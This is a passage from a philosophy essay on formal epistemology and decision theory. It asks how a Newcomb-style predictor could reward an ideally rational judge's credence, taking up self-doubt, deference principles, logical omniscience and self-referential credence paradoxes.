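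Some philosophers would say that a substitute agent has no credence to reward while it is deliberating. Hájek argues against them in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He describes someone who knows all about the decisions facing two people and knows that they are one of the two, but not which. If this person can't have credences about their own choice, they can't have credences about both people's choices. They also have no reason to single out either one, so they can't predict anyone. By the same logic, a judging agent that began to suspect it was Ann would have to give up its estimate of her. That would be so odd that it seems better to allow the substitute agent a credence.

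### Rational agents who doubt themselves

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, asks what a perfectly rational agent should believe about its own perfection, and it isn't obvious that the agent should be certain of it. In an example of Elga's, ground control warns a pilot that his air will very probably run low on oxygen, which would impair his reasoning without his noticing. In fact the air stays normal and he reasons perfectly, but he would still be overconfident if he ignored the warning.

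A substitute agent with a warning like this couldn't be sure of making the right choice. If the right choice is to leave the money, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it will slip and take the money, x is 0.9 instead of 1.

Self-doubt is also a problem for the principle that people should defer to the ideal credence by averaging the values they think it might have. Elga and Christensen show this with an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. You glance at it when it reads 12:17, but you can't tell that reading from the minutes on either side. It seems that you should be 99% confident that the time is between 12:16 and 12:18, with your confidence divided about equally among the three minutes. If the clock had read 12:16 or 12:18, the range you should be confident of would have shifted by a minute, and you should have been only 66% confident that the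 time was between 12:16 and 12:18. Averaging the ideal credences for the three possible readings therefore gives about 77%, not 99%.

So you think 99% is the right confidence if the time is 12:17, and too high in the other two cases. Averaging gives 1/3 × 99% + 2/3 × 66% = 77%, which seems too low for someone who can see roughly where the hand is.

*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* replies that ideal agents make only random errors, not systematic ones, so the example does not count against averaging. This would mean that the person looking at the clock is not an ideal agent, which seems harsh because their eyesight is at fault, not their reasoning.

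Elga keeps the 99% and changes the principle. A candidate for the ideal credences may not be certain that it is the ideal one. When you suppose that it is, you are supposing something it doesn't know, so you should use the credences it would have if it learned this too. His New Rational Reflection says

Cr(A, given that P is ideal) = P(A, given that P is ideal),

where Cr stands for your credences and P for the candidate's.

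In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue that the new principle is too weak. In their example, applied to Ann, an onlooker is 50% confident that she will leave the money, and knows that the supposedly ideal credence that she will leave it is 0.2 if she is going to leave it and 0.8 if she is going to take it. If the onlooker supposes that the ideal credence is 0.2, they can infer that she will leave the money. A judge with that credence would infer the same if it learned that its credence was ideal. So the onlooker obeys the new principle, even though the "ideal" credence always favors the wrong outcome and anyone who used it to choose their bets would lose every time.

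Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to base any decision on the expert's credences rather than your own. Suppose the ideal credence is 0.9 if Ann will leave the money and 0.2 if she will take it. In both cases it is closer to the truth than the onlooker's 0.5, so the onlooker should prefer to base decisions on it. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. For any quantity, if you suppose that the expert's estimate is at least some number, your own estimate should be at least that number too.

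Total Trust replaces a narrower principle that Dorst proposed in *Evidence* to explain how evidence can guide people who doubt their own rationality. He conjectured that the narrower principle was strong enough, but the later paper gives a case with three possibilities in which someone obeys it and still expects to lose by letting the expert decide.

This affects what players expect to win. Under the averaging principle, a player who is 50% confident of leaving the money expects the box to hold $500,000. If the ideal credence is instead 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the player does, the same player expects it to hold $550,000.

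A perfectly rational judge might even think its own credence irrational. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen 2026) discusses the proposal that people may lose confidence in a theory of rational belief while continuing to believe as it prescribes. Such a judge might have a credence of 0.2 that Ann will leave the money and suspect that the rational credence is 0.3. Many philosophers think that no rational agent could be in this state. If one could, the predictor would have to pay according to the judge's actual credence, 0.2.

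### Knowing all of mathematics

Suppose Ann decides each game by a digit of π so far along that nobody can compute it before she plays. A machine works it out afterwards and acts for her. She leaves the money if the digit is 0 or 1. As far as anyone can tell, these digits come up a fifth of the time, which fits her record, so an ordinary judge who knows her method will have a credence of 0.2 that she will leave the money.

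Under the standard laws of probability, anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of everything that follows from them, including each digit of π. A perfectly coherent judge's credence that Ann's digit is 0 or 1 is therefore 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. Ann's box then holds either a million dollars or nothing, and no limited agent can tell which. Her prize still averages about $200,000 over many games, but the predictor can no longer fill the box correctly unless it is mathematically omniscient too.

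One could use a less demanding ideal. In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, Dogramaci (2018) suggests replacing the requirement that rational people obey the probability laws with the claim that they have justification to conform to them. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit would then have justification for certainty about it, but wouldn't necessarily be irrational to stay at 0.2. So the predictor could use a judge that reasons flawlessly with limited computing power. The predictor would still have to specify how much power, because a judge with a faster computer or more time might know the digit.

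Omniscience is also a problem for a substitute agent that follows FDT. Such an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave each answer. But a procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so one of these suppositions is mathematically false. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a false supposition. So "if the procedure output 'take', the box would be empty" would be no better supported than "if the procedure output 'take', the box would be full". Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for handling such suppositions. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output can at least treat both answers as open, so FDT may be easier to apply to limited agents than to perfect ones.

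### Rewards with no ideal credence

Now suppose the predictor adds an envelope to the table and puts $100 in it exactly when the ideal credence that the envelope is full is below 0.5. A perfectly rational judge knows this rule. If the judge's credence is below 0.5, the envelope is full, and a judge that knows its own credence should be certain that it is full. If its credence is 0.5 or higher, the envelope is empty, and it should be certain of that. Whatever credence the judge has, knowing it gives the judge reason to change it, because the rule has no fixed point.

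White's version of uniqueness fails here because it says that exactly one attitude is rational. The philosopher Richard Feldman's version could still be true, since it says only that the evidence justifies at most one attitude, but the predictor needs White's version.

Reaber rejects answers that have the judge settle for the credence that comes closest to matching the chance, which here is 0.5. He finds it absurd to be 50% confident of something whose chance you know to be 0, even if other credences would be further off. He also rejects the idea that the judge's credence could be the whole range from 0 to 1. People who defend such ranges have in mind cases where the chances are unknown, and here the judge knows the exact chance.

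Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that agents should suspend judgment in response to a similar puzzle, the Probabilistic Liar. That seems sensible for the envelope too. But if a judge that suspends judgment has no credence below 0.5, the envelope is empty, and a judge that notices this seems to have a good reason to stop suspending judgment.

In 2013, Michael Caie drew the more radical conclusion that rational credences may have to break the laws of probability. In his case, a proposition is true if and only if the agent's credence in it is below 0.5. Consider a judge that is 50% confident that the envelope is full and 100% confident that it is empty. The envelope is empty, since 0.5 isn't below 0.5, so the judge's total squared error is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. The best a coherent judge can do is 0.5 for each, with a total error of 0.5. So if accuracy is what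 matters, it is better for the judge to be incoherent. This would be a problem for the predictor, because it would get 0.5 if it asked how confident the judge was that the envelope was full, and 0 if it subtracted the judge's confidence that it was empty from 1.

Schechter says in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* that Caie's paradox requires an agent who can perfectly distinguish credences below 0.5 from higher ones. Reaber thinks this kind of dilemma arises only for "hyperidealized" agents. Real mind readers and introspection are inexact, so in real cases the chance should change gradually with the credence, and there will then be a fixed point. He doesn't call any of his arguments for this conclusive. His view is fairly reassuring for people like Ann and Ben, but it doesn't help the predictor, whose reference agent is hyperidealized by design.

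Reaber worries that even ordinary agents like us may face a real dilemma. In Reaber's "Guessing Game", someone asks you whether your credence in a proposition was above 0.5 at an earlier moment, and you plan to answer honestly. If you say it was probably not, the chance of the proposition becomes 0.9. Any other answer makes the chance 0.1. You can't settle on a credence and keep it, because your answer will make it wrong. The best you can do is stay near 0.5 until you know what you will say and then jump to 0.9 or 0.1, even if you have learned nothing else.

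Schechter presents his own paradox, which doesn't require a predictor or introspection. Let L be the sentence "The rational credence in L is 0". He assumes that it is never rational to give any credence to a claim of the form "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". If A is L, both halves of this claim are equivalent to L, so the rational credence in L is 0. This conclusion is L itself, so we have proved L, and the rational credence in something we have proved can't be 0. One way out is to deny that L has a rational credence, but then some apparently meaningful sentences have no ideal credence.

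The predictor can avoid such sentences and envelopes by rewarding only credences about what players do, but a contrary player could bring the problem back. Suppose Ben resolves to leave the $1,000 exactly when the ideal credence that he will leave it is below 0.5. If he can always work out that credence, and the judge knows of his plan, no credence fits. He can't work it out if the judge has evidence he lacks, or if its reasoning is too difficult for him to reproduce. And if he makes enough mistakes that his chance of leaving the money falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the ideal credence rises from 0 to 1, a credence of 0.5 fits, and his box holds $500,000.
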